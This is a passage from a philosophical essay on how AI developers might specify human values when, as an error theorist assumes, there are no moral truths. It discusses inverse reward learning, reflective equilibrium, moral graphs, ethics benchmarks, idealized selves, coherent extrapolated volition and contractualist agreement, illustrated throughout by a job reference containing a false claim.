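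Preferring the simpler explanation does not rule out the second woman, however absurd she seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. By that measure the two women are about equally simple, since a programmer can turn one description into the other by adding two minus signs. Some even stranger explanations are among the simplest of all. In one, the person wants nothing and her planner produces her actual behavior anyway. In another, she wants at each moment exactly what she then does, so she never makes a mistake.

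A sensible account of a person is probably longer than these, because it has to say how strong each of her biases is. In one experiment, digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include details like this. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer but don't prove it, and they admit that their results require a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account was a single character, but choosing the language for that reason would assume the answer.

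Their poker example shows how inspecting a person's reasoning might also help. Alice holds three kings and two tens, counting the cards on the table, and she will lose only if Bob holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be relying on his confidence. Someone who knew which part of her brain represented the cards could inspect her reasoning, and if they saw that she was calculating from the cards, they could conclude that she wants the money.

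Without such access, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting rationally. The formula for reward models includes one such assumption, that people usually choose the response they value more but sometimes err at random. Economists and computer scientists call this Boltzmann rationality. If developers reversed the sign in the formula, it would assume that raters usually pick the response they value less, and the same 60% would give the honest letter a score 0.41 *lower* than the false one. The raters' choices are consistent with either formula, though no one would build a reward model with the reversed one.

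How much an observer can learn about someone's values depends on such assumptions. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can estimate how much someone values each option, with bounded error. If she assumes only that the person's choices become nearly as good as possible over time, she can learn the person's favorite action in each situation, but nothing general about how the person values the other actions. But people aren't perfectly Boltzmann-rational, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites evidence that a wrong model of behavior can lead to large errors about what someone wants.

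Developers could also assume particular biases, or rely on people's judgments of one another. Most people would agree that the woman who writes the good reference wants her friend to get the job, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from such agreement that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation. But the agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and another in which people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational.

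Worley cites this result as a further reason why an AI needs normative assumptions. That shouldn't trouble an error theorist much, because the assumptions don't have to be moral ones. Whether Alice wants money is a question about her psychology, and it can have an answer even if her behavior doesn't reveal it. The assumptions matter more when a person's own attitudes conflict. Suppose the user asks for the false reference late at night and regrets it in the morning. Whether we conclude that she values honesty or loyalty depends on whether we treat the request as a lapse or the regret as a loss of nerve. There may be no further fact about which was the mistake, in which case the assumption partly determines what her values are.

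### Reflective equilibrium as a training method

We can learn more by asking people for their reasons. If valuing something means judging that one has a reason to promote it, as Street thinks, then a click is a poor record of what someone values. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about preferences in general in *Full-Stack Alignment*. A ranking can show that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, but not that the first cares about finding the truth and the second about people's safety. Without these reasons, their disagreement looks like a difference in taste, and neither group has an argument to answer.

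The best-known method for working through reasons is *reflective equilibrium*, which the political philosopher John Rawls introduced in 1971. A person starts with judgments about particular cases, looks for principles that account for them, and revises whichever seems weaker when a judgment and a principle conflict. In the *wide* version, which Norman Daniels developed, she also tests both against background theories, such as what psychologists know about bias. She stops when they all fit together, and resumes if something new disturbs the fit.

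Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, thinks developers already do something like this. The text a model first learns from resembles people's unexamined intuitions, and raters' choices resemble their more considered judgments. Some companies guide the rest of the training with a written list of principles, or "constitution". The main difference, according to Brophy, is that developers usually correct the model's responses to fit the principles without revising the principles in light of the responses.

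He proposes revising principles and judgments in light of each other. Developers would draft principles with help from the public, test them on cases, compare the results with ethical theories and scientific evidence, and change the principles when they persistently conflict with firm judgments. Suppose the draft says "help users with any lawful request". When developers test it on the job reference, most of the people they consult reject the letter with the false claim. The developers learn how much employers rely on references and add "unless this would mislead someone who relies on the result". A grader then scores responses against the new wording.

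This would improve on a principle that nobody reconsiders. It also gives a developer reasons she can show a critic, which a reward model doesn't. But Brophy offers it as a way of justifying moral beliefs, which an error theorist can't accept. She could still adopt it because she wants her principles to be consistent and to fit what people care about.

The classic objection is that people can reach different equilibria. Nadia and Tom, the two developers who disagree about loyalty and honesty, could each revise their principles carefully and end up further apart. Brophy replies that we can compare equilibria as scientists compare theories, by their scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence. Scientists prefer theories with these virtues partly because they hope they are closer to the truth. If there is no moral truth, the simplicity of Tom's principles gives Nadia no reason to adopt them unless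 she wants simple principles. Brophy also suggests that several equilibria might be a strength, and that different groups could have different constitutions. But then someone has to decide which constitution governs a letter from a member of one group to a member of another.

Brophy hasn't tried his proposal on a model. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that language models could help by producing counterexamples and spotting inconsistent judgments, but cautions that fluent writing doesn't prove they are morally reliable.

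Some evidence suggests that coherence can supply training data. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used an algorithm that looks for moral labels that fit together, without asking people for any. Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on human labels, or better. This probably doesn't show that seeking coherence leads to the same answer from every starting point, because the models had already learned from a large amount of human writing and were scored on existing sets of moral questions. A model that had learned from the writings of people like Caligula might also find a coherent set of labels.

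### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) go further than Brophy in collecting reasons from actual people. They define values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for their own sake. If you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you need one that is open, but you may *value* one quiet enough for a real conversation.

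Their method has two stages. In the first, a chatbot interviews each participant about how an assistant should answer a difficult question. If she replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks what she has paid attention to when making such choices. It then lists those things under a short title on a "values card", which she can edit. In the second stage, participants read short stories about someone who moves from choosing by one card to choosing by another, and they say whether that person became wiser. If most of them agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second, labelled with the context where it holds. The cards and arrows make up the *moral graph*.

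The researchers use PageRank, an algorithm first designed for ranking web pages, to find the best value for a context. A card ranks highly if people judge it wiser than other highly ranked cards. A developer could then look up the top card for a context and have a rater or a model score how well each response follows it. For the job reference, the context might be "when helping someone could mislead a third party", and an arrow might run from "do what my friend asks" to "help my friend in a way she won't have to hide".

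The researchers tried this with 500 people who were representative of the United States in age, sex and politics. Participants could choose between questions about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a boy who won't do his homework, and the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6. The typical session took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. It contained only one small cycle, like the one among Ana, Ben and Carla, and the researchers left its arrows out. Afterward, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had been placed fairly.

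That is impressive agreement on questions like abortion, but the stories may have produced some of it. GPT-4 wrote them and was instructed to make each move from one value to another seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants who agreed may have been judging the values or may just have been persuaded by a well-told story, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't yet know how much a convincing story can sway people.

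An error theorist can use the graph without believing that some values really are wiser, because the researchers define a judgment of wisdom in terms of a person's psychology. She considers one value wiser than another if, once she has learned to choose by the first, she no longer needs the second. But the graph combines many people's answers, so the developer still has to choose the participants and the rule for counting their answers. In the trial, the rule affected the ranking of "Informed Autonomy", the card that women who had considered an abortion wrote most often. As more people took part, the card rose toward the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. They take its rise as a sign that the method finds expertise, but the evidence is thin, since the card came from only about 13 of 60 conversations with these women.

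Klingefjord and colleagues hadn't yet trained a model on a moral graph when they published these results, and they say their method doesn't resolve conflicts in which one side must lose. *Full-Stack Alignment*, which all three wrote with a larger group, argues for "thick models of value", which record how people justify their values and how those values fit together. Edelman and colleagues describe this approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

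### Whether a benchmark can measure ethics

Developers who train an assistant by any of these methods will want to know how well it worked. AI researchers usually measure progress with a benchmark, a set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is.

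LaCroix and Luccioni's main argument is that a benchmark needs correct answers to compare a system's answers with. If moral realism is false, there are no correct answers to moral questions, and philosophers disagree about whether it is false. They use the example of the Moral Machine, an online game in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The results show what people say on average, and they think it is a fallacy to infer from this what a car ought to do. They add that even if there are moral facts, the world contains too many rare situations for any test to cover.

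The first argument is a little too simple, because constructivists think moral questions can have correct answers, yet they are not realists of the usual kind. Error theorists should still accept it, since they think there are no correct moral answers for a score of 92% in ethics to measure.

The argument doesn't apply to a benchmark for fit with people's values, because there are facts about what people say they value, and a system's answers can match them more or less closely. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares language models' answers with people's answers to the World Values Survey, and reports that advanced models don't reflect the diversity of human values. Rare situations are still a problem, as they are for tests of driving and medicine, but they are a reason to read scores cautiously rather than to stop measuring. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves recommend talking about values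 instead of ethics, because this forces researchers to say whose values they mean.

Who provides the judgments may matter less for comparing systems than for training them. *Whose Gold?* finds that experts' labels and ordinary crowdworkers' labels ranked the models in the same order, despite disagreement about individual items. The two rankings could still differ on a longer list of models with closer scores.

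A developer also has to decide how to measure an assistant's fit with people's judgments. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) aims to make a model's answers vary as people's do, instead of training it toward a single correct answer. Suppose again that 60% of people prefer the honest letter. One assistant always writes it, and another writes it 60% of the time. A benchmark that counts how often an assistant writes the letter that a randomly chosen person prefers gives the first 60% and the second 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A benchmark that measures how closely an assistant reproduces the split in opinion gives the second a perfect score, even though 40% of its letters contain a false claim and employers can't tell which ones.

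## Idealized selves and extrapolated values

An assistant that reproduces people's judgments also reproduces their mistakes. Some people who prefer the letter with the false claim may not realize that a better-qualified applicant will lose the job because of it, and others may have clicked in a hurry. A developer could try to correct for this by aiming at what people would prefer if they knew the relevant facts and had thought about them properly. This would require an idealization procedure.

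### From an ideal observer to an ideal self

On Roderick Firth's 1952 version, an act is right if any *ideal observer* would approve of it, and this observer isn't an idealized version of any particular person. The observer knows all the nonmoral facts, can imagine them vividly, has no personal stake, stays calm, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth leaves moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because the theory is meant to explain what those facts are.

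In 1986 Peter Railton instead gave an account of what is good for a particular person. Roughly, it is whatever a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. The two selves can need different things. A woman who knew everything would have no use for an encyclopedia, but she would probably want her ignorant self to own one. Philosophers call theories like this *ideal-advisor* theories.

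Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea back to John Stuart Mill, who thought that we should ask people who know both of two things which is better. Sobel's examples show why actual desires seem a poor guide to what is good for a person. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. Someone else doesn't want to eat pineapple because he has never tasted it, though he would love it. On theories of this kind, a person's informed desires make things good for her, rather than just being evidence of what is good for her.

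David Lewis applied the same approach to value in general. In *Dispositional theories of value* (2009, first published in 1989), he held that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He pointed out that this leaves open what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. According to Sobel, Lewis required the idealized person to imagine her options with complete accuracy, but not to know every fact.

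Michael Smith proposed a more ambitious theory in the symposium that Lewis wrote for, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989). Smith thinks an act is right for someone if and only if she would want to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. One candidate principle is that if somebody is in pain and you can relieve it, relieving it is to that extent desirable. Such principles would apply to every rational creature, so everyone who deliberated by them would want the same thing.

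Smith admits there may be no such principles. In that case, he says, judgments that some act is right are strictly speaking false, and people must either accept an error theory or revise their idea of rightness. An error theorist, who thinks there are no such principles, can still use the rest of Smith's procedure, but then it only shows what a particular person would want after a particular change, and other people may want something else.

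Smith finds this prospect alarming. People who grew up in Leningrad love Leningrad, and they don't think Berliners are mistaken to love Berlin. If caring about justice were like this, we could dislike people who don't care about it, but Smith argues that we couldn't sensibly disapprove of them. An error theorist probably has to accept something like this, but she may reply that dislike is enough to stop her from building an assistant that helps such people.

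### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first people to work on making superintelligent AI safe. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that the goal of such a system should be what humanity as a whole would want if it were idealized.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, and that someone who just hands him box A hasn't helped him. To find humanity's volition, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had matured further together.

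Some of these changes go well beyond correcting errors of fact. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says he wants to because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky includes other people's company in the extrapolation because he doesn't want to extrapolate the person Fred would become alone in a padded cell.

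In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. A strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. It would give a person's extrapolated wish less influence the harder the wish was to predict (*spread*), the more she contradicted herself (*muddle*), and the harder it would be to explain the wish to her present self (*distance*). If the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would consult a programmer or shut down.

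The proposal doesn't require any moral truths to exist. If some moral argument would persuade every human who heard it with an open mind, the extrapolation would reveal this, but Yudkowsky doesn't expect there to be one.

Yudkowsky leaves most of the details unspecified. He calls the process that takes in information about Fred's brain and produces Fred's volition the "dynamic", and describes its central step as "something complicated". He recognizes that the name doesn't guarantee anything about the process, since somebody could give the same name to one that imagines a potted plant in Fred's place and interprets the waving of its leaves. He also gives no formula for weighing the strength of people's wishes against the number of people who hold them, and doesn't settle how much faster people should think or how far they should mature before the AI consults them.

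Yudkowsky answers that the first version only has to be good enough to find out what people would like to replace it with, and the replacement might not involve extrapolation at all. But programmers still have to write the first version. He allows that different reasonable starting points might lead to the same final version or to different ones, each acceptable by its own standards. In the second case, humanity's future depends on which starting point the programmers picked.

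### Why correct a desire that can't be wrong?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch raises a problem for theories like Railton's. If a person's desires are what make things good for her, it isn't clear what could be wrong with the desires she already has. Enoch compares this to checking the time. When I want to know the time, I make sure my watch has a charged battery, because the time doesn't depend on my watch. If the time were whatever my watch displayed, a weak battery couldn't make the watch wrong, and I would have no reason to replace the battery.

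Idealizing desires gives more believable results, which is the obvious reason to do it. Idealized desires don't imply, for example, that a miserable marriage is good for a woman who wants it. Enoch grants that the results are better, but he doesn't think this is enough to justify idealizing. A philosopher who picks a procedure because it gives the right results seems to have some other way of knowing which results are right, and then the desires are no longer the source of value.

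Sobel replies that there is something for the procedure to get right, namely what the options are like. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart is imagining a happy marriage to him, but the marriage would not be happy, so in a sense she doesn't want the one she would get. Sobel compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers have her cleanse her palate between flavors and vary the order in which she tries them, so that she responds to the ice cream and not to, for example, the taste of her toothpaste. They can do this without knowing which flavor she will choose or supposing that there is one she ought to choose.

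Sobel's answer is a good justification for adding information. A user who thinks her false claim will harm nobody wants to do her friend a harmless favor, and the letter isn't harmless. But the answer doesn't justify the other changes that idealizers make. People can know exactly what each option is like, as Fred may know what killing Steve would be like, and still have inconsistent desires or desires they wish they didn't have.

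The ice cream test also works because tasting pistachio doesn't usually change a person's palate, whereas learning about a way of life can change what she cares about. Sobel had earlier argued that nobody could get an accurate impression of every life open to her. For instance, after experiencing many possible first kisses, she can't experience another as someone who has never kissed anybody. He considers this a serious difficulty but still thinks informed desires give the most plausible account of well-being. Enoch stood by his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, pointing out again that these philosophers rarely count all of a person's actual responses.

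An error theorist can avoid most of this dispute. According to Sobel, Enoch concedes that his objection doesn't affect people who offer idealization as a revision of ordinary thinking about value, which is how an error theorist would offer it. Since she doesn't claim that informed desires make anything good, she only needs a purpose that idealizing would serve, such as sparing users from regret. But that purpose limits how much idealizing she has reason to do. If she wants users not to regret their letters, she has a reason to tell them about the other applicant, but little reason to consult versions of them who have thought about reference letters for a thousand years.

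### Choosing the procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used to think that some view of this kind was probably correct, but he now doubts that idealized selves can provide an authoritative standard. He imagines a version of himself with full information, which would have to be something like a mind the size of a galaxy because no human brain could hold it all. This enhanced self shows him its favorite world, where light bounces among tiny mirrored machines. The machines are computing something for which the original Carlsmith has no concept, and which the enhanced self describes as a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, but the enhanced self warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

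Carlsmith would come to agree with his enhanced self if he went through the procedure, but that doesn't show the procedure is a good one, because he would also come to agree with a torturer if a surgeon rewired his brain in the right way. Nor can he choose the procedure that preserves his values, because on this view his values are whatever the right procedure produces. He therefore needs some other way to choose, and he considers whether his own attitudes should play any part.

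If there are no facts about value, full information is the most promising way to idealize a person's values, because a fully informed person has nothing left to learn. But Carlsmith doubts that information would settle much, since it doesn't resolve conflicts between things she wants for their own sake. The order in which she learns things may also matter. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may well call it brainwashing, but after reading it she will think it opened her eyes. Without facts about value, neither description is the correct one. A designer could add further conditions, such as empathy or a calm mood, but an error theorist can't defend them by claiming that calm people see values more clearly. She would be adding them because she likes what calm and empathetic people tend to want.

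The procedure could instead be the one the person herself favors. But many people have no view about this, and those who do may be torn. This approach also lets her opinions about procedures override everything else she cares about, without explaining why. If she wants a colleague to fail but wishes she didn't, both are desires, and it isn't obvious why the wish should win. The approach also implies that she could never be mistaken about the procedure. Someone who favors strictly impartial reflection might learn that it would make her indifferent to her own children. She would probably start to doubt the procedure, but this approach implies that her doubt is unfounded.

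Carlsmith then considers idealizing a person by the procedure she would favor if she were idealized. This is circular, like choosing the best voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. Requiring the idealized self to approve of the procedure that produced it doesn't help, because a thorough enough brainwashing would meet the requirement. Ten copies of her could spend a thousand years checking each step, but it is hard to say why there should be ten copies rather than a hundred, or why their own work shouldn't be checked. Yudkowsky recognizes a similar limit, remarking that we can't get an answer by asking our volitions if that is our only method.

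These difficulties would matter less if most idealization procedures led to similar results, and Carlsmith thinks the procedures may at least agree in ruling some things out. For example, hardly any plausible idealized version of him would want to spend his life eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake by the standards of nearly all of them.

Carlsmith concludes that he partly has to choose for himself when his idealized selves disagree. A friend was distressed to think that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self. He suggests treating idealized selves as advisors, and he trusts them less as they become harder to understand.

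Carlsmith thinks such a choice differs from picking between identical options, because the person making it isn't indifferent, but he admits he hasn't worked out an account of this. The friend hates cruelty now, which seems a perfectly good reason to reject his Voldemort self. His choice is therefore contingent but not groundless. Carlsmith has less basis for choosing when he looks at the mirrored machines, because he can't tell what he would be giving up.

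A developer making this choice would be in a more awkward position than Carlsmith or his friend, because she would be choosing a procedure for other people. A user who finds her informed self repellent can decline to follow its advice, but she may never get the chance if her assistant already acts on that self's wishes.

### One person and three consistent selves

The choice of procedure matters even for small changes to an ordinary person. Suppose that the user accepts all of the following:

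1. References must contain no falsehoods.
2. Small falsehoods to help friends are fine.
3. References are no exception to what holds for small falsehoods generally.

She considers the claim that her friend supervised a team of five a small falsehood. These attitudes are inconsistent, but giving up any one of them would remove the inconsistency. To see why it matters which one she gives up, suppose she also wants to get another friend out of a dull dinner by texting her about an imaginary burst pipe.

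| Attitude she gives up | Job reference with the false claim | Text about the burst pipe |
|---|---|---|
| References must contain no falsehoods | Write it | Write it |
| Small falsehoods to help friends are fine | Leave out the claim | Don't write it |
| References are no exception | Leave out the claim | Write it |

Each row gives a different alignment target. A procedure that only makes her consistent permits all of them, so the result is underdetermined.

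More demanding procedures would narrow the result, but in different directions. One procedure has her give up whatever she holds least firmly. If she has always felt a little uneasy about lying for friends, she becomes honest in both cases. Another preserves as many of her verdicts about particular cases as it can. She disapproves of false references and approves of lying to get friends out of dinners, so she keeps both verdicts and decides that references are a special case. A third has her imagine vividly what another year without work would do to her friend, which may weaken her objection to false references. People ordinarily do all of these things when they think something over.

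Learning more facts may settle the matter. If she objects to falsehoods in references only because she thinks employers rely on references, she may well drop the objection when she learns that this employer never reads them. Idealization would then be useful, and she would probably be grateful for it. But she may already know all the relevant facts about employers and still feel the conflict.

Yudkowsky would call this muddle, and his AI could leave the question open until she made up her mind. An assistant she has asked to write a letter can't really do that, because writing nothing would be refusing. It could sensibly ask her which attitude she would rather give up, but then her own decision would settle the matter, and the assistant wouldn't need an idealized self.

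### Whether reflection would bring people together

If one person's attitudes can develop in several directions, different people's attitudes can probably diverge too. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers whether people who reflected under good conditions would reach the same values. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is more likely if there are moral facts, and unlikely if there aren't.

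Their discussion of antirealism focuses on subjectivists, who think that the right outcomes are those that a person, or some idealized version of her, would prefer. People would converge if there were one objectively correct way to idealize them. But subjectivists doubt that anything is objectively correct in matters of value, so it would be odd for them to make an exception for idealization procedures. If each person instead uses the procedure she prefers, people will differ over how much weight to give their intuitions, which arguments to accept, and how far they are willing to move from their present views.

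Agreement on values would still leave many questions open. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that two people both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. The two still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it and which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently. If no fact about the experiences settles how valuable they are, both people would reach the same answer only by a remarkable coincidence.

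People agree about a great deal now, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is partly because people haven't reflected much. Two people who walk ten meters from the same spot, in any direction, will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. AI advisors might greatly extend people's reflection, because they could simulate millions of years of it for each person from many starting points. They would also remove factual errors, which account for a good deal of present disagreement.

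The comparison with walking holds only if nothing makes people's values converge. Moral facts might have done so, but an error theorist can't appeal to those. She can still appeal to human nature, since people have similar brains and mostly dislike the same sorts of suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill think these shared preferences are far too weak to produce the precise agreement they have in mind.

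A small calculation suggests that they are right about precise agreement. Suppose a person has ten separate conflicts like the user's, each with three possible solutions. She then has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, consistent selves. Now suppose human nature is a strong influence, so that 90% of people settle each conflict the same way and the rest divide evenly between the other two solutions. If people settle their conflicts independently, any two of them will agree about a given conflict 81.5% of the time, but about all ten only about 13% of the time.

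Whether this counts as convergence depends on what the agreement is for. Moorhouse and MacAskill need a lot of agreement, because they think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Two people who disagree slightly about which experiences are best could each think the other's ideal future wastes most of its potential value. A developer deciding how an assistant should handle references needs much less agreement. It may be enough for her that most people's idealized selves would object to the false claim, even if their reasons differ and they disagree about the burst pipe.

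Even if people's idealized selves agreed, their actual selves might ignore them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a man buying a birthday present for his partner. He may suspect that after endless ethical reflection he would no longer give his partner's interests special weight, and would spend the money on something else. Most people in his position would still buy the present. Hearing the arguments might not change this, because an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may have no effect on him in an afternoon. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare presenting such an argument to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

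### Idealization in current training

Current training methods idealize people a little. A reward model learns from many raters, so if each occasionally picks the wrong response by accident, these errors largely cancel out. But combining ratings doesn't remove a mistake that most raters share. If nearly all of them believe that employers ignore references, the model learns what people with that belief prefer. Developers can also give raters more time or show them the results of a fact check, which brings their choices closer to informed ones.

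The moral graph of Klingefjord and colleagues goes further, because participants judge whether someone who moves from one value to another has become wiser. This is close to asking participants what kind of person they would like to be, though their answers still come from their current selves. When developers train a model on written principles, the principles may reflect a good deal of thought, but usually the developers' rather than the users'.

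A developer could idealize people more deliberately by training the reward model only on the choices they make after learning more about the situation. She would ask users to choose between the two letters, have them read about the other applicant and how employers use references, and then ask them to choose again. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer the false claim at first, and 45 still prefer it after reading. Training on the second choices would then teach the assistant to leave out a claim that the first choices would have taught it to include. But if the last thing users read had been about the friend's long search for work, perhaps 55 would have preferred the claim. So the developer has to decide what users read, in what order, and when they have read enough.

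This method also works only for changes that people can undergo. We can open box B for Fred and see whether he wants the diamond, but we can't collect the choices of a user who knows everything. An assistant meant to act on those choices would have to predict them, and a grader would have no real choices to check the predictions against. In practice, the assistant would therefore learn the grader's idea of what a wiser user would want.

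Yudkowsky advises a person helping a friend not to extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people make such predictions badly and are too inclined to interfere in one another's lives. He thinks a superintelligence would need different precautions. But an assistant that knows a user only from a short conversation has little to base a prediction on either. If it followed his advice to human helpers, it would mention the other applicant to the user and then go by her answer. She might understand and still want the false claim in the letter. Her informed preferences would then support writing it, and the developer could object only on behalf of somebody else, such as the employer or the other applicant.

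## Agreement between people under fair or ideal conditions

A developer who wants to consider the employer and the other applicant, whatever the user prefers, could ask which rule for reference letters everyone involved would accept. As things stand, there probably isn't one, because the friend and the other applicant want the same job. Philosophers who base morality on agreement therefore ask what people would accept under fair or ideal conditions.

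### Rawls, Scanlon and Habermas

Rawls asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) which principles people would choose for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* lists what the veil hides: everyone's social status, race, gender, assets, abilities and psychological dispositions, including the chooser's own. The choosers know only the interests they share as free and equal persons. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* adds that they are mutually disinterested, so each tries to do well for herself without caring how the others do. Someone who doesn't know whether she is rich or poor can't favor the rich, so even a selfish person has to consider every position.

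Rawls argued that such people would first choose equal basic liberties. They would then allow social and economic inequalities only if the better positions were open to everyone and the inequalities most benefited the worst off. In the reference letter case, a chooser wouldn't know whether she was the friend, the employer or the other applicant. If the false claim gets the friend the job, the other applicant loses it and the employer hires the weaker candidate, so the chooser would probably rule the claim out.

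In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, people know who they are but can raise only certain objections. An action is permissible if the agent can justify it to others by principles that no one could reasonably reject. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) sets out three limits on the reasons for rejecting a principle. The reasons must be personal, meaning they concern effects on people. They must be individual, so many small complaints don't add up to a large one. They must also be generic, meaning they concern what anyone in a given position would face, not one person's peculiar tastes.

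One possible principle would let assistants add small falsehoods to references for people who badly need work. The other applicant can object that anyone in her position could lose a job because of a lie she never hears about. The friend can object to a stricter principle, because anyone in her position could be out of work for longer. The friend's complaint seems weaker, since a truthful letter might still get her a job. The other applicant's complaint is no stronger if a thousand employers would each waste an afternoon interviewing someone unsuitable.

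Jürgen Habermas thought that people have to justify norms by discussing them with each other. On his account, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion that anyone can join, where people can question any claim and the only pressure on them comes from argument. A philosopher can't conduct this discussion alone, because she doesn't know what the others would say. She can imagine choosing behind Rawls's veil by herself, because everyone behind it has the same information.

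### Moral words in the procedures

Rawls, Scanlon and Habermas all define their procedures with words that sound moral. Rawls requires *fair* conditions of choice, Scanlon looks for principles that no one could *reasonably* reject, and Habermas requires discussion among *free* and *equal* participants. If these words carry moral content, error theory applies to them, and no conditions are fair in the sense required. If they don't, the procedures can still produce results, but nothing gives those results moral authority.

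Rawls openly built moral judgments into his procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these include judgments about fair bargaining, people's freedom and equality, and the irrelevance of race, sex and class to what people should get. He addressed citizens who already accept liberal values and want to know what follows from them. An error theorist thinks those citizens' beliefs about justice are untrue, so she can't use them as premises.

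She could remove the moral content by defining "fair" as "chosen by people who don't know their own position". It would then be a plain fact that certain principles are fair, but someone who learned the definition could ask why they should care, just as they could about Lillehammer's blips.

Scanlon's test is harder to state without moral assumptions. If a principle is reasonably rejectable whenever rejecting it would serve someone's aims, the consistent Caligula rejects every principle that forbids torture, his victims reject every principle that allows it, and no principle about torture passes. To avoid this result, one has to call Caligula's objection unreasonable, which is hard to justify without a moral judgment. The three limits on reasons don't obviously exclude his objection either, because he can complain on his own behalf about what a ban on torture would do to anyone with his tastes.

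Habermas tried to avoid moral premises by claiming that anyone who argues seriously already accepts the rules of discussion. If I try to convince you by argument, it makes little sense for me to forbid you to answer. But I can avoid this commitment by not arguing with you, or by arguing and then doing as I please. Ferrero's defense of Korsgaard had a similar weakness, since an activity's rules don't gain authority just because we can't escape the activity.

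### Wanting agreement for one's own reasons

An error theorist can reply that she doesn't need moral authority. People may want to live on terms that others accept, which gives them hypothetical reasons to look for such terms. A company may want employers to trust its letters, and a citizen may want neighbors who don't resent her. Many people also want to be able to justify their conduct to others, and Scanlon thinks this desire moves people to be moral. Someone may keep the desire after learning that no moral claim is true, since she may still hate the thought of being unable to justify herself to an applicant she cheated.

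This reply works for many people, but it gives the least reason to agree to those who could do well without an agreement. A company far ahead of its rivals might not need anyone's consent, and its managers might not mind resentment. If so, they would be making no mistake by their own standards in refusing to agree.

People's reasons for wanting agreement also may not support agreements that nobody actually made. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. An employer who has hired the wrong person won't trust the assistant more on hearing that he would have accepted its policy from behind a veil of ignorance, so a company that wants trust has more reason to seek actual agreement. Someone who wants to be able to justify themselves has more reason to care about hypothetical agreement, because they want to have a good answer even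 if nobody ever asks.

People who want agreement may still want different procedures for reaching it. Someone with savings and a good lawyer has a reason to prefer open bargaining, because she can walk away from a bad deal, and someone with neither has a reason to prefer the veil of ignorance. They can't settle this disagreement by choosing a procedure from behind the veil, because they would have to accept the veil first.

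### Fair principles instead of true ones

The political theorist Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that developers should look for fair principles rather than the true moral theory. In a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), he doubts that anyone could know they had found the true theory. Many people have thought they had, and some went on to do terrible things to others. He adds that even someone with justified confidence in a theory would have to persuade other people. Rawls thought that people who deliberate freely will reach different conclusions about what matters, so universal agreement on one theory would take coercion. Gabriel considers it a form of domination to impose even a true theory through a powerful technology.

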